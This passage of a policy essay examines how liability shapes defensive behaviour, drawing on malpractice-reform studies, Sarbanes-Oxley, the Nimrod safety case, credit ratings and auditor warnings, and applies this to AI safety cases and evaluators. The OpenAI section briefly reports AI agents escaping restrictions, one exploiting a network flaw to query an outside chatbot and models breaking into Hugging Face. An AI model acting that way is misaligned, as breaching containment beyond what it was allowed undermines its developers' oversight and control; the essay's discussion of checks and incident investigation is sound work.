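A cap reduces what a doctor's insurer pays after she loses a lawsuit, but three states went further and made it much harder for her to lose. Texas in 2003, and Georgia and South Carolina in 2005, changed the liability standard for emergency care from ordinary negligence to gross negligence, or what Texas calls "willful and wanton" negligence. MDedge, a medical news service, reported that lawyers in those states described the change as "virtual immunity" for emergency doctors.

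Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care*, compared the three states with ten neighbouring ones from 1997 to 2011, using records of 3,868,110 visits by Medicare patients to 1,166 hospitals. Emergency departments seemed an ideal place to look for extra tests, because the doctor usually knows little about the patient and has a scanner close by.

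The change made almost no difference. CT and MRI use and hospital admissions did not fall in any of the three states. Charges per visit fell by 3.6% in Georgia (confidence interval 0.9% to 6.2%) but did not fall in Texas or South Carolina.

Millions of visits make the averages precise, but only three states changed their law, so an unrelated event in one of them could have hidden an effect. Doctors may also have kept their old habits because they did not know about the new rule or did not trust it to last. Distrust would have been reasonable, since Georgia's supreme court struck down the state's damage cap in 2010. Still, if fear of losing a lawsuit were the main reason for emergency scans, Waxman and colleagues should have found at least some decline in scans over several years.

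### Military hospitals, where some patients cannot sue

The cleanest comparison comes from the US Military Health System, which insures active-duty personnel and their families. Federal law prevents active-duty patients from suing over their treatment by military doctors on a base. Their spouses, children and retired colleagues can sue over care in the same building, and everyone can sue a civilian hospital:

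| | Treated on a base | Treated at a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty patient | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Family member or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

Frakes and Gruber (2019) used the records of nearly 12 million people treated between 2003 and 2013, and concentrated on those who stayed in hospital. Base hospitals might provide less care than civilian ones for reasons unrelated to liability, so Frakes and Gruber measured that difference using family members, who could sue in either place. Any extra gap for active-duty patients should come from the immunity from lawsuits. They also used the closure of several base hospitals, which moved active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

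By either method, spending on hospital patients who could not sue was about 5% lower. Diagnostic testing was 22% lower, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary by NBER, the US economics institute that first issued the paper. Frakes and Gruber found no sign that patients who could not sue were more likely to die or return to hospital, but they did not regard this as conclusive.

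They call the 5% "suggestive evidence", with good reason. Military doctors are more likely than other doctors to be on salary, and so less likely to earn anything from an extra scan. Active-duty patients are younger and fitter than most people in hospital, and nobody knows whether fit patients attract more defensive care or less. The comparison also fails if base hospitals treat soldiers differently from their families for other reasons, such as wanting to get soldiers back to duty quickly. The base closures reduce that concern but don't remove it.

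In the same setting, Frakes and Gruber later found that doctors who could not be sued performed more caesarean sections, even though this is the operation that critics of malpractice law most often call defensive. Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed the evidence on obstetrics and found no consistent pattern. Across all the reforms and procedures, they count ten findings of less intervention, ten of more and 30 of no detectable change.

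One reason may be that operations can injure people and lead to lawsuits, so liability discourages some procedures while encouraging others. Avraham and Schanzenbach (2014), who studied heart patients, add that doctors who face less liability may be less careful or talk patients into more treatment, which some economists call "offensive medicine". So more treatment after a liability reform does not prove that doctors were never defensive, because they may have cut one kind of care and added another.

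### Why immunity did more than caps

Doctors rarely pay damages themselves because most carry malpractice insurance. Insurers seldom charge a doctor more because of one claim, so a cap on what the insurer pays changes little for her. She still faces the stress, lost time and damage to her reputation that a claim brings. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite data showing that 31% of US doctors have been sued at some point and that more than 70% of claims end without a payment. A cap does not reduce the distress of a suit that the doctor eventually wins.

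In the evaluator's sum, a cap lowers L, the size of her loss, but insurance has already made L small. The gross negligence rule lowers q, the chance that a court blames her if something goes wrong. Neither stops a patient from filing a claim, whereas immunity does, which would explain why testing fell most in the military study. However, the gross negligence rule changed q a lot and had very little effect, so the legal odds cannot fully explain extra testing.

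Doctors' beliefs about their risk of being sued may matter more than caps on damages. Emily Carrier and colleagues matched office-based doctors' worries about malpractice to their patients' records and found that the doctors who worried most tested more aggressively, whether or not their state had a cap. MDedge's report on the study, *Defensive medicine tied to physician perceptions, not damage caps*, includes Carrier's warning that doctors have many reasons to order a test. If caps do not calm doctors, comparing states with and without them will underestimate how much care results from fear of lawsuits, though it will still correctly show that caps do not reduce that care.

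Frakes (2015) offers a different explanation, that caps limit what an injured patient can collect but leave the standard of care unchanged. If courts expect a scan because most doctors order one, skipping it is still negligent under a cap, even though the damages may be lower. Frakes argues that changing how the law sets the standard would affect practice more than the reforms legislatures have chosen. The emergency-department study is hard to reconcile with this view too, unless one distinguishes forgiving a breach of the standard, as Texas did, from rewriting the standard so that skipping the scan is not a breach.

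Pay complicates all of these comparisons. Frakes also found that the amount of defensive care depends on how much doctors profit from doing more. Under fee-for-service, a scan ordered out of fear of a lawsuit also earns money, so removing the fear may change nothing. This could be why salaried military doctors responded to immunity while emergency doctors in Texas hardly responded to near-immunity. No study has separated the effects of pay and liability well enough to be sure.

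### Whether the extra care is wasted

The value of a defensive test to the patient depends on what it finds. A doctor might normally scan for a blood clot in the lungs when she puts the chance of one above 2%. Fear of a lawsuit could lead her to scan less likely cases too, adding 1,000 patients a year. If their average risk is 1%, ten of them have clots, and a good scan might find nine. If the scan also wrongly reports a clot in 3% of patients without one, about 30 people will take blood thinners they do not need, and some may bleed badly.

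Treating nine people in time for a condition that can kill may well justify 1,000 scans and 30 false alarms. But if the extra patients have an average risk of 0.2%, the scans will find about two clots and produce the same 30 false alarms. Although the doctor's motive is the same in both cases, extra testing tends to be worth less as she extends it to patients at lower risk.

In *Negative Tests and the Efficiency of Medical Care*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2014) studied CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, using a 20% sample of Medicare claims from 2000 to 2009. They estimated how selective each doctor was from how often the scans came back negative. Doctors with similar patients differed enormously in how selective they were, and those who were less experienced or worked in high-spending areas tested more low-risk patients. Abaluck and colleagues were not studying liability, and they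 point out that nobody can judge how much testing is efficient without making assumptions about the cost of a scan, the benefit of treatment and the rate of error.

Unneeded tests can harm patients as well as waste money. CT scans expose patients to radiation, and a scan for one problem often turns up a harmless abnormality that leads to a biopsy or an operation. *A hurdle and negative binomial model approach to analyzing the gender differences*, a 2025 paper on imaging, cites estimates that 20% to 50% of all scans are unnecessary, though fear of lawsuits accounts for only some of these. Needless tests also occupy scanners and staff that sicker patients are waiting for.

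Defensive medicine also does a slower kind of harm, because the standard of care depends on what other doctors do. Once most surgeons scan every patient with back pain, one who relies on a careful examination looks negligent, even if she is right about who needs a scan. Each defensive doctor therefore makes the others slightly easier to blame, and a practice can become compulsory without anyone having shown that it helps.

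The best evidence of waste is that patients did no worse when they got less care. Kessler and McClellan found this for heart disease, and Frakes and Gruber for military patients. Some of the most direct evidence comes from a 2022 study described by Courtemanche and Garuccio. Doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics after caps on damages, but hospitals did not see more patients with the infections that antibiotics prevent.

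But death and readmission are crude measures. A missed tumour may take years to kill, and mortality figures don't capture the benefit of a scan that spares someone months of worry or the wrong treatment. If 5% less care harmed one patient in several thousand, most of these studies would be too small or too short to detect it. Whether liability prevents injuries is a separate question with its own research, some of which gives less support to weakening liability.

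### How large the effect is

The usual national figure comes from Michelle Mello and colleagues, who estimated in 2010 that the US liability system and the defensive medicine it causes cost $55.6 billion in 2008. *Does Defensive Medicine Change the Behaviors of Vascular Surgeons?* reports that this was 2.4% of health spending. Mello and colleagues added separate estimates of payments to patients, legal and administrative costs, doctors' lost working time, and defensive care. Defensive care was by far the largest part, at about $46 billion, or 2% of health spending, and the least certain. Spending out of fear of liability isn't recorded directly, so the estimate extends a few studies of particular patients, mainly Kessler and McClellan's, to the whole country. The doubts about the heart-patient results therefore apply to this estimate too.

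The military study suggests a similar order of magnitude using a different method. Hospital care accounts for roughly a third of US health spending, so a 5% effect confined to hospitals would come to a little under 2% of the total. If outpatient care responds as strongly, the figure could approach 5%. Either figure is hard to reconcile with Price's 26%. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, one of the military study's authors also concluded that doctors treat patients less intensively when those patients cannot sue, and that the effect on national spending is limited.

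That 5% is the effect of removing the right to sue altogether, which no state proposes. Estimates for the reforms that states do pass range from a 5% to 9% fall in Medicare spending on heart patients in the 1980s to a 4% to 5% rise in Medicare spending on doctors' and outpatient services after the caps of the 2000s.

Courtemanche and Garuccio read the literature as favouring caps, concluding that caps reduce total spending and the use of care other than testing and obstetrics, with no clear harm to patients. Their conclusion about total spending looks too confident, because by their own account the better-designed studies of it disagree, and two of the largest found that Part B spending rose. Their method of tallying results also makes it hard to distinguish studies showing that a cap has no effect from studies too imprecise to detect one. They acknowledge this and choose cautious wording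 to allow for both possibilities.

The conclusion about care other than testing is better supported, because several well-designed studies agree that doctors perform fewer heart procedures after caps on damages take effect. Moghtaderi and colleagues, whose work did most to weaken the case that caps save money, found the same thing, so the two camps disagree mainly about total spending. Neither camp has shown that caps reduce testing, which doctors name first when they talk about defensive medicine. The strongest evidence that lawsuits increase testing comes from a hospital system where most doctors are salaried and some patients cannot sue.

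## Paperwork as protection: internal-control reports and safety cases

Paperwork is probably the easiest way for a signer to protect herself, but research on defensive medicine reveals little about it. Economists can count scans and operations from hospital bills, but not extra paragraphs in a patient's notes. Better evidence comes from company accounts and military aircraft.

A lawsuit usually begins long after the decision it concerns, when few witnesses remember much. The court compares what the defendant did with what a careful person would have done, so an evaluator with a dated log of 400 failed attacks on a model's filters is in a much stronger position than one who only remembers trying hard. Companies in the US also have a direct incentive to keep such records. Since 1991, federal sentencing guidelines have allowed judges to reduce a convicted company's fine if it had an effective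 compliance programme, which companies prove mostly with documents.

A log can mislead when the evaluator writes it with a future lawsuit in mind. Suppose she ran out of time before trying attacks spread over several conversations. Noting this would help the next engineer more than anything else in the log, but it would also help anyone suing her. If she leaves it out, every sentence in the log is still true, but readers will think the filters are safer than her tests showed.

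### Certifying company accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes senior people at companies listed in the United States sign for records that they could not possibly check themselves. Three of its sections matter here:

- **Section 302** requires the chief executive and the finance chief to certify every quarterly and annual report. They state that they have read it, that to their knowledge it contains nothing materially untrue, and that they have told the auditors about any fraud or serious weakness they found.
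- **Section 906** adds criminal penalties. An officer who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximum is 20 years and $5 million.
- **Section 404** covers internal controls, the checks that keep errors and theft out of the accounts. One example is a rule that whoever adds a new supplier cannot also approve payments to it. Managers report each year on whether the controls work, and must disclose any "material weakness", a flaw that could plausibly let a serious error through. At larger companies the outside auditor also gives an opinion.

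An officer who certifies only what she knows can protect herself by not asking, which was a weakness in Tsetis's proposal for AI executives. Section 302 addresses this by also making officers certify that they have set up controls to bring important information to them and have recently checked those controls.

No chief executive can inspect thousands of ledgers, so many companies have division heads sign statements for the finance chief, and the division heads have their own managers sign statements for them. This can alert top executives to problems that would otherwise have stayed hidden, but it also lets the chief executive cite other people's signatures in their own defense.

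Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, was the first chief executive charged under the Act. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him. Four years later a judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, ordered him to pay $2.9 billion.

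### What the control reports cost and what they achieved

In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, expected section 404 to cost the average company about $91,000 a year. After the first year, a trade body surveyed 217 companies and found an average cost of $4.4 million. Those companies were large, but the SEC's estimate was still far too low.

Auditors had spent much of that money testing and documenting routine controls. In 2007 regulators told them to concentrate on the areas where a serious error was most likely, and an SEC survey found that the average cost fell from $2.9 million to $2.3 million. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in 2025 that companies' audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, when they first needed an auditor's opinion on their controls.

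Some of the evidence on accuracy comes from restatements, which are corrections to a company's published accounts. They became more common after the Act, peaked in 2006 and had fallen by more than half by 2012. The rise may have happened because the new controls were uncovering old errors, and the fall because accounts had improved or checking had become less thorough.

*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviews more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It reports that informed parties surveyed thought the Act had improved financial reporting. The Act's direct costs were substantial and fell hardest on small companies, though they declined over time. Reporting quality seems to have risen, but Coates and Srinivasan find only weak evidence that the Act caused the improvement. The D&O Diary's *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014) notes that many of the dire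 consequences critics predicted did not happen, but that it is hard to show the Act has done good overall.

Companies with more than $75 million of publicly held shares had to comply with section 404 from 2004, while smaller ones had several more years. One of the better studies of the rule, Peter Iliev's 2010 paper *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies close to that line. Those that had to comply paid their auditors more and reported their profits more cautiously, and the market value of small companies fell on balance. So the rule changed the accounts, although more cautious accounts are not necessarily more accurate.

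The control reports themselves look less useful. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012), Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that later restated their accounts because of errors they traced to weak controls. Only about a third had reported the weakness while the errors were occurring, and that proportion declined over time. The others had told investors that their controls worked.

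In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu then compared what happened to the two groups after they restated their accounts. Shareholders were more likely to sue companies that had reported the weakness, and those companies' managers and auditors were more likely to lose their positions. Rice and colleagues suggest that managers who have disclosed a problem cannot plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it. Companies that disclosed weaknesses may also have had worse ones, which would explain some of the difference. But if the pattern is mostly about disclosure, the law punishes honest reporting more than false reporting. An evaluator who notes an unexplained problem in her file runs the same risk of being punished for disclosing it.

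### The Nimrod safety case

A control report mostly gives a yes-or-no answer, while a safety case has to give reasons. The British Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers now write them for railways, hospitals and high-rise buildings.

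Under a safety-case regime, the regulator asks the operator to show that its precautions are enough, rather than telling it which ones to take. This suits new technology, for which nobody yet knows the right rules, and is one reason AI developers like safety cases. Writing the argument should also expose gaps in it. If it does, a signer who works on the record to protect herself will find real dangers.

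On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand in Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a pipe carrying very hot air through a compartment next to a fuel tank. The compartment had no fire suppression system. The pipe dated from about 1969, and modifications in about 1979 and 1989 had increased the danger.

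The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two parts and the ministry's Nimrod project team wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident. The reprinted executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, sets out what went wrong:

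1. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards in its log marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of them, Hazard H73, was the fire risk from the hot pipe.
2. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.
3. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.
4. The ministry's project team did not read the reports carefully either. It signed, and later rated Hazard H73 "Tolerable".

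So the log did contain an entry for the fire risk that probably destroyed the aircraft, but nothing required anyone to resolve an open hazard before signing.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The people writing the safety case already had their conclusion, so the work became a "tickbox" exercise. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech he gave after becoming a judge, Haddon-Cave recalls that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The crews and engineers at the Nimrods' base had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

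Haddon-Cave's speech lists a dozen faults he found in military safety cases generally. Consultants wrote them at great length, partly to justify their invoices. The cases gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and described ageing aircraft as they were designed decades earlier. Auditors checked whether the process had been followed but seldom whether the argument was good. He called the result "paper safety" and thought it worse than useless, because it gave people false confidence.

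Fear of being sued explains little of this. The companies had a contract to complete, the ministry had a regulation to satisfy, and hardly anyone expected to find a problem. The case is weak evidence on whether liability produces empty paperwork, but it shows that experienced engineers can easily produce it without that pressure. More personal liability might even have helped, if it had made the people who signed the reports read them first.

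### Named duty-holders

Haddon-Cave said in another speech, *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, many of which were meant to clarify who was responsible for what. The ministry set up a Military Aviation Authority in 2010 and introduced duty-holders, named officers who are legally accountable for the risk to life from a group of aircraft. There are usually three levels of duty-holder, from a local commander up to the head of the service.

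The duty-holder must be satisfied that each risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that reducing it further would cost far more than the reduction is worth. Otherwise, the duty-holder must reduce the risk, refer it to a more senior officer or stop the flying. The duty-holder still depends on engineers, because other people vouch for the aircraft's design. But when an aircraft's main fire hazard is marked "Open", one particular officer is now responsible for dealing with it, and that officer commands the people whose lives are at risk.

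This duty is stricter than liability for a signature, because it lasts as long as the aircraft flies and the duty-holder has the power to ground it. Of the people who sign for AI systems, the company officer is the closest match, since an outside evaluator has the liability but not the power to halt the system. It is hard to tell whether the change has prevented accidents, because military aircraft rarely crash and the Nimrod MR2 fleet retired in 2010.

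Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that writers would start from what might go wrong, and to have the people who run a system write them in-house. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. Writing safety cases in-house need not conflict with the demand for independent AI evaluators, because an outsider can still check an argument that insiders wrote, which was QinetiQ's job.

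### Records as a defence for AI developers

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that thorough documentation would make frontier AI safer and lower developers' liability. Their legal argument begins with a 1932 case in which a court found that a tugboat's owner had breached its duty of care because the boat lacked a working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. Courts can therefore expect more than an industry's usual practice, and may look to voluntary standards to decide what is reasonable.

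For AI, one such standard is the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. A developer that can document that it followed the framework has evidence of reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues also cite a study of nuclear operators in which researchers consulted judges, lawyers and insurers. It found that good records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its exposure to liability and make insurance and finance easier to get.

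This reading of negligence law is plausible, but it rests on legal reasoning and comparisons with other industries. Kierans and colleagues do not measure whether developers with better records lose fewer lawsuits. NIST's guidance calls for a plan to halt any system that poses unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues think many companies lack such a plan and may already be negligent, especially if they have publicly promised to follow the guidance. So a developer that writes down a standard and then ignores it could be worse off in court than one that wrote nothing.

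Records also affect people within the same company differently. Suppose the minutes of a release meeting show that a safety researcher objected and the chief executive overruled her. If individuals are liable, the minutes protect the researcher and expose the chief executive. The researcher then has a good reason to put her objection in writing, which is useful if someone acts on it, but the chief executive has a reason to keep the discussion off the record.

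Kierans and colleagues recognize that paperwork can be an empty formality. They cite research on Japan's nuclear regulation before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when officials and companies followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". They want records to show how a company engaged with a danger, and they recommend that every major model release have a safety case that covers any abilities that surprised the developer during training.

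### OpenAI's safety reviews

Safety cases were still only a goal for OpenAI in September 2026, because each new level of capability adds complexity, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The document OpenAI published in November requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or drop the release, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

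Reviewing models before public release partly answers the main complaint of Feakins and colleagues, that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" but left out much of the method. Engineers start a safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until the system is retired, so the argument can change what they build. Most published outlines of AI safety cases focus on release and argue that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe to fly mainly because of decisions its designers made years earlier, and testing is only one step. A safety case that begins after training can justify or block a model's release, but it cannot change how the developer trained the model.

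Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes the more basic objection that safety cases make people reason worse, and he thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. The Nimrod safety case gives Greenblatt's worry some support, since everyone involved set out to show that the aircraft was safe.

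OpenAI also writes documents mainly to show that it complies with the law. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, explains how its practices line up with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). A regulator needs such a document, but it is not evidence that any particular model is safe.

### Telling a useful record from a protective one

A useful test of a safety record is whether it could have led someone to refuse sign-off. That requires someone to write down in advance which results would stop the project, and to have the power to stop it. The Nimrod safety case fails this test, because 40% of the hazards in its log were open and this did not delay the sign-off. OpenAI has stopped work several times. In August it kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that its models behave as intended, as Help Net Security's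 *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after an agent used a flaw in network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot.

Both pauses came after models had broken out of their restrictions, when the decision to stop is fairly easy. It would be more impressive if a gap in the written safety argument led a review to hold back a model that had caused no trouble.

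An outsider should also be able to check the record, which takes more than reading it. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. An AI evaluator would need to rerun some of the developer's tests, add her own and see results that the developer left out of its summary. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigations. OpenAI also has outsiders test its most capable models before release. These are real checks, but they cover an incident and finished models, and checking the argument for continuing a training run would require access during the run.

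A useful record is updated when the system changes. If a safety case claims that a model in training cannot reach the internet, September's incident disproved that claim. The engineers who handled the incident should know which part of the argument failed and should have rewritten it. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI added two independent layers of network blocking, a repair that a revised safety case should record. Engineers who have never seen the document, as at the Nimrods' base, cannot correct it.

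The record should list what its authors did not test and which dangers remain unresolved. If the Sarbanes-Oxley evidence is a guide, this is the information signers have most reason to omit, so its absence is better evidence of their incentives than of the system's safety. A court or regulator that wants such admissions would have to treat them as evidence of care, at least where the signer then acted on them. One way to check whether the signer acted is to compare the first draft of the safety case with the signed version and see whether the developer repaired anything in between.

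## Harsher verdicts that tell readers less: credit ratings, audits and earthquake advice

A signer who leaves awkward findings out of her file may still give an honest verdict, but she can also protect herself by calling more things dangerous. An investor who loses money on a bond that an agency rated safe may sue the agency, but hardly anyone sues over a bond that was rated risky and paid out in full. If courts punish only missed dangers, a signer can lower her legal risk by raising more false alarms, with little downside for herself.

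### What a lower threshold does to a warning

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 AI agents, 40 of which are dangerous. Her results fall into three groups:

| Test results | Agents | Dangerous agents | Chance that an agent is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Mixed | 160 | 16 | 10% |
| Clean | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |

At first the evaluator warns only about the agents with bad results. She issues 40 warnings, and 20 are correct. Then a new law makes her liable for dangers she misses, so she starts warning about agents with mixed results too. She now issues 200 warnings, and 36 are correct. She misses four dangerous agents instead of 20, but 18% of her warnings are correct, down from 50%.

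The effect on safety depends on what deployers do with a warning that implies an 18% risk. In the earlier example, an agent that could do $2 billion of harm was worth releasing if the risk was below 33%. Deployers who follow that rule would act on the old warnings and ignore the new ones. They would use all 1,000 agents, including the 20 dangerous ones that the old warnings would have stopped, so the stricter evaluator would double the number of dangerous agents in use from 20 to 40.

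If the possible harm is $20 billion, the limit is 4.8%. Deployers act on all 200 warnings and only four dangerous agents get through, so the lower threshold is clearly better. Her approval also becomes more reassuring, because only 0.5% of the agents she passes are dangerous, down from 2.1%.

She could avoid the problem by telling deployers which of the three groups each agent was in and letting them apply their own limits. Likewise, if a rating agency marked every company down by one grade, investors who noticed could add the grade back. Readers lose information only when a signer gives the same verdict to cases she could have told apart, which is easy when the verdict is yes or no.

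### Credit ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. S&P's grades run from AAA down to D, for default. Bonds rated BBB- or higher count as investment grade, and lower-rated bonds count as speculative, or "junk".

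In 2007 and 2008 the credit rating agencies had to downgrade huge numbers of mortgage-backed securities that they had rated among the safest investments. Courts had often treated ratings as opinions protected by the First Amendment, so investors had to show that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. In response to the downgrades, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, which let investors sue an agency that knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. It also let the SEC suspend an agency's registration for a class of securities if its ratings were inaccurate. These penalties fall on the agency and not the analyst, so the evidence concerns enterprise liability rather than personal liability.

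Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, tested two predictions. Liability might make agencies investigate harder and rate more accurately. Or it might make them lower companies' ratings whatever their analysts believed, so investors would learn to discount bad ratings. The second prediction comes from a model by the economist Stephen Morris, in which an adviser with doubts about affirmative action recommends it anyway for fear of seeming racist. The policymaker learns nothing from the advice because it is the same whatever the adviser thinks.

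Dimitrov and colleagues studied 26,625 rating announcements on the bonds of non-financial US companies between January 2006 and May 2012. They adjusted for each company's finances and compared ratings before and after the Act:

- **Lower ratings.** The odds that a bond had a speculative rating were 1.19 times as high after the Act.
- **More false warnings.** The odds of a speculative rating on a bond that did not default within a year were 1.84 times as high. For a typical bond, the probability rose by about 14 percentage points.
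- **Weaker reactions to downgrades.** Before the Act, a downgrade lowered the price of a company's bonds by 1.02% on average, and afterwards by 0.65%. The fall in its share price shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%. Reactions to upgrades did not change significantly.

The effects were much stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share. The odds of a false warning rose about eightfold there, compared with 1.35-fold elsewhere. Earlier research suggested that Moody's and S&P guard their reputations more carefully where they face less competition. Dimitrov and colleagues concluded that the agencies had become more protective of their reputations and that their ratings had become less useful.

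There are good reasons to doubt the finding about false warnings. Before any adjustment, the share of false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2% after the Act, because companies were recovering from the recession. The increase appears only when the analysis holds companies' finances constant. The measure is also crude. Few companies default in any given year, so nearly every junk bond counts as a false warning, although a junk rating does not predict default within 12 months. Dimitrov and colleagues got similar results when they allowed two years, but most junk bonds survive that long too.

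The Act also applied to every agency at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. To check whether the economic recovery could explain the results, Dimitrov and colleagues looked at the years around the 2001 recession. Ratings became harsher then too, without the Act, but the change was no larger where Fitch was weak, and share prices reacted to downgrades as strongly as before. The recovery is therefore a less likely explanation, but still a possible one.

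deHaan (2016), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about accuracy. This study covered 2004 to 2013 and included all outstanding ratings, because an agency that leaves a rating unchanged is still making a judgment. Of the bonds that defaulted before the crisis, 27% had been investment grade a year earlier. None of those that defaulted during or after it had been. False warnings became less common after the crisis, and the agencies got better at ranking bonds from safest to riskiest. The ranking matters most here, because agencies that had merely marked everyone down, or lumped good and bad companies together, would not have improved it.

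deHaan's results do not show that liability worked, though. Missed defaults had already fallen to zero during the crisis, before Congress passed the Act, and deHaan puts the improvement down to public criticism and regulatory pressure in general. Both studies leave out financial companies such as Lehman Brothers, which still had an investment-grade rating when it filed for bankruptcy.

deHaan agrees with Dimitrov and colleagues that the market relied less on ratings after the crisis. Interest rates on company loans followed ratings less closely, and fewer loan contracts tied the interest rate to the borrower's rating. deHaan's explanation is that the mortgage failures had damaged the agencies' names. Lenders did turn away from Fitch less than from its two larger rivals, which had attracted more of the blame. If deHaan is right, readers were discounting the agencies' old mistakes and not their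 new caution.

The studies may disagree partly because they compare the period after the Act with different earlier periods. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, examined 1,180 downgrades from 2003 to 2014 and found that bond prices reacted most strongly during the crisis. Dimitrov and colleagues included the crisis in their "before" period, so some of the weakening they measured may be a return to normal. Jankowitsch and colleagues found that downgrades moved prices more after the Act than in the calm years before the crisis, but only for simple bonds. They found no significant change for companies that are harder to analyse, such as banks or firms with many lines of business.

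They argue that complicated companies cost more to investigate, so the Act gave agencies enough reason to investigate only the simple ones. This is plausible, but Dodd-Frank also began removing rules that required investors to rely on ratings, and their results reflect both changes.

The evidence that ratings became stricter is better than the evidence that they became less informative. deHaan also found lower ratings in four of six tests, after adjusting for companies' finances. Stricter ratings can hurt the companies being rated. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after the Act than similar companies without ratings, apparently because they feared another downgrade.

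### Auditors who warn that a company may fail

US auditors who have substantial doubt that a company will stay in business over the next year must say so in their report, in a warning called a going-concern opinion. An auditor who gives this warning may lose the client, and may hasten its failure by frightening lenders. If the auditor gives no warning and the company collapses, its shareholders may sue. Within a year, researchers can count both the companies that survived after a warning and those that failed without one, which is impossible to do with the equivalent errors in most safety verdicts.

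Here the law reduced liability instead. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made it harder for investors to sue and usually limited an auditor's damages to its own share of the blame. According to a research summary in the Journal of Accountancy (2001), the Act also made going-concern reporting a legal duty, which gave auditors a clearer obligation to warn that a company might fail.

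Auditors then warned less often. Geiger and Raghunandan (2002), in *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment*, studied audit reports on 1,871 financially stressed companies. After adjusting for each company's size, its level of stress and whether it had defaulted, they found that auditors were less likely to issue a warning in 1996–97 than in 1992–93, and less likely again in 1999–2000.

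The threat of liability had apparently been producing some correct warnings, not just false alarms whose loss would do little harm. *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 2006) covers 694 companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 2001. Auditors were significantly less likely to have warned about such a company after the Act, and the drop was largest among the six largest audit firms, which probably had the most to lose from lawsuits before it.

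The study covers only bankrupt companies, so it cannot show how many false alarms auditors avoided by warning less. The Act also applied nationwide during a boom, when auditors may have become more optimistic for other reasons. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that liability only adds useless caution.

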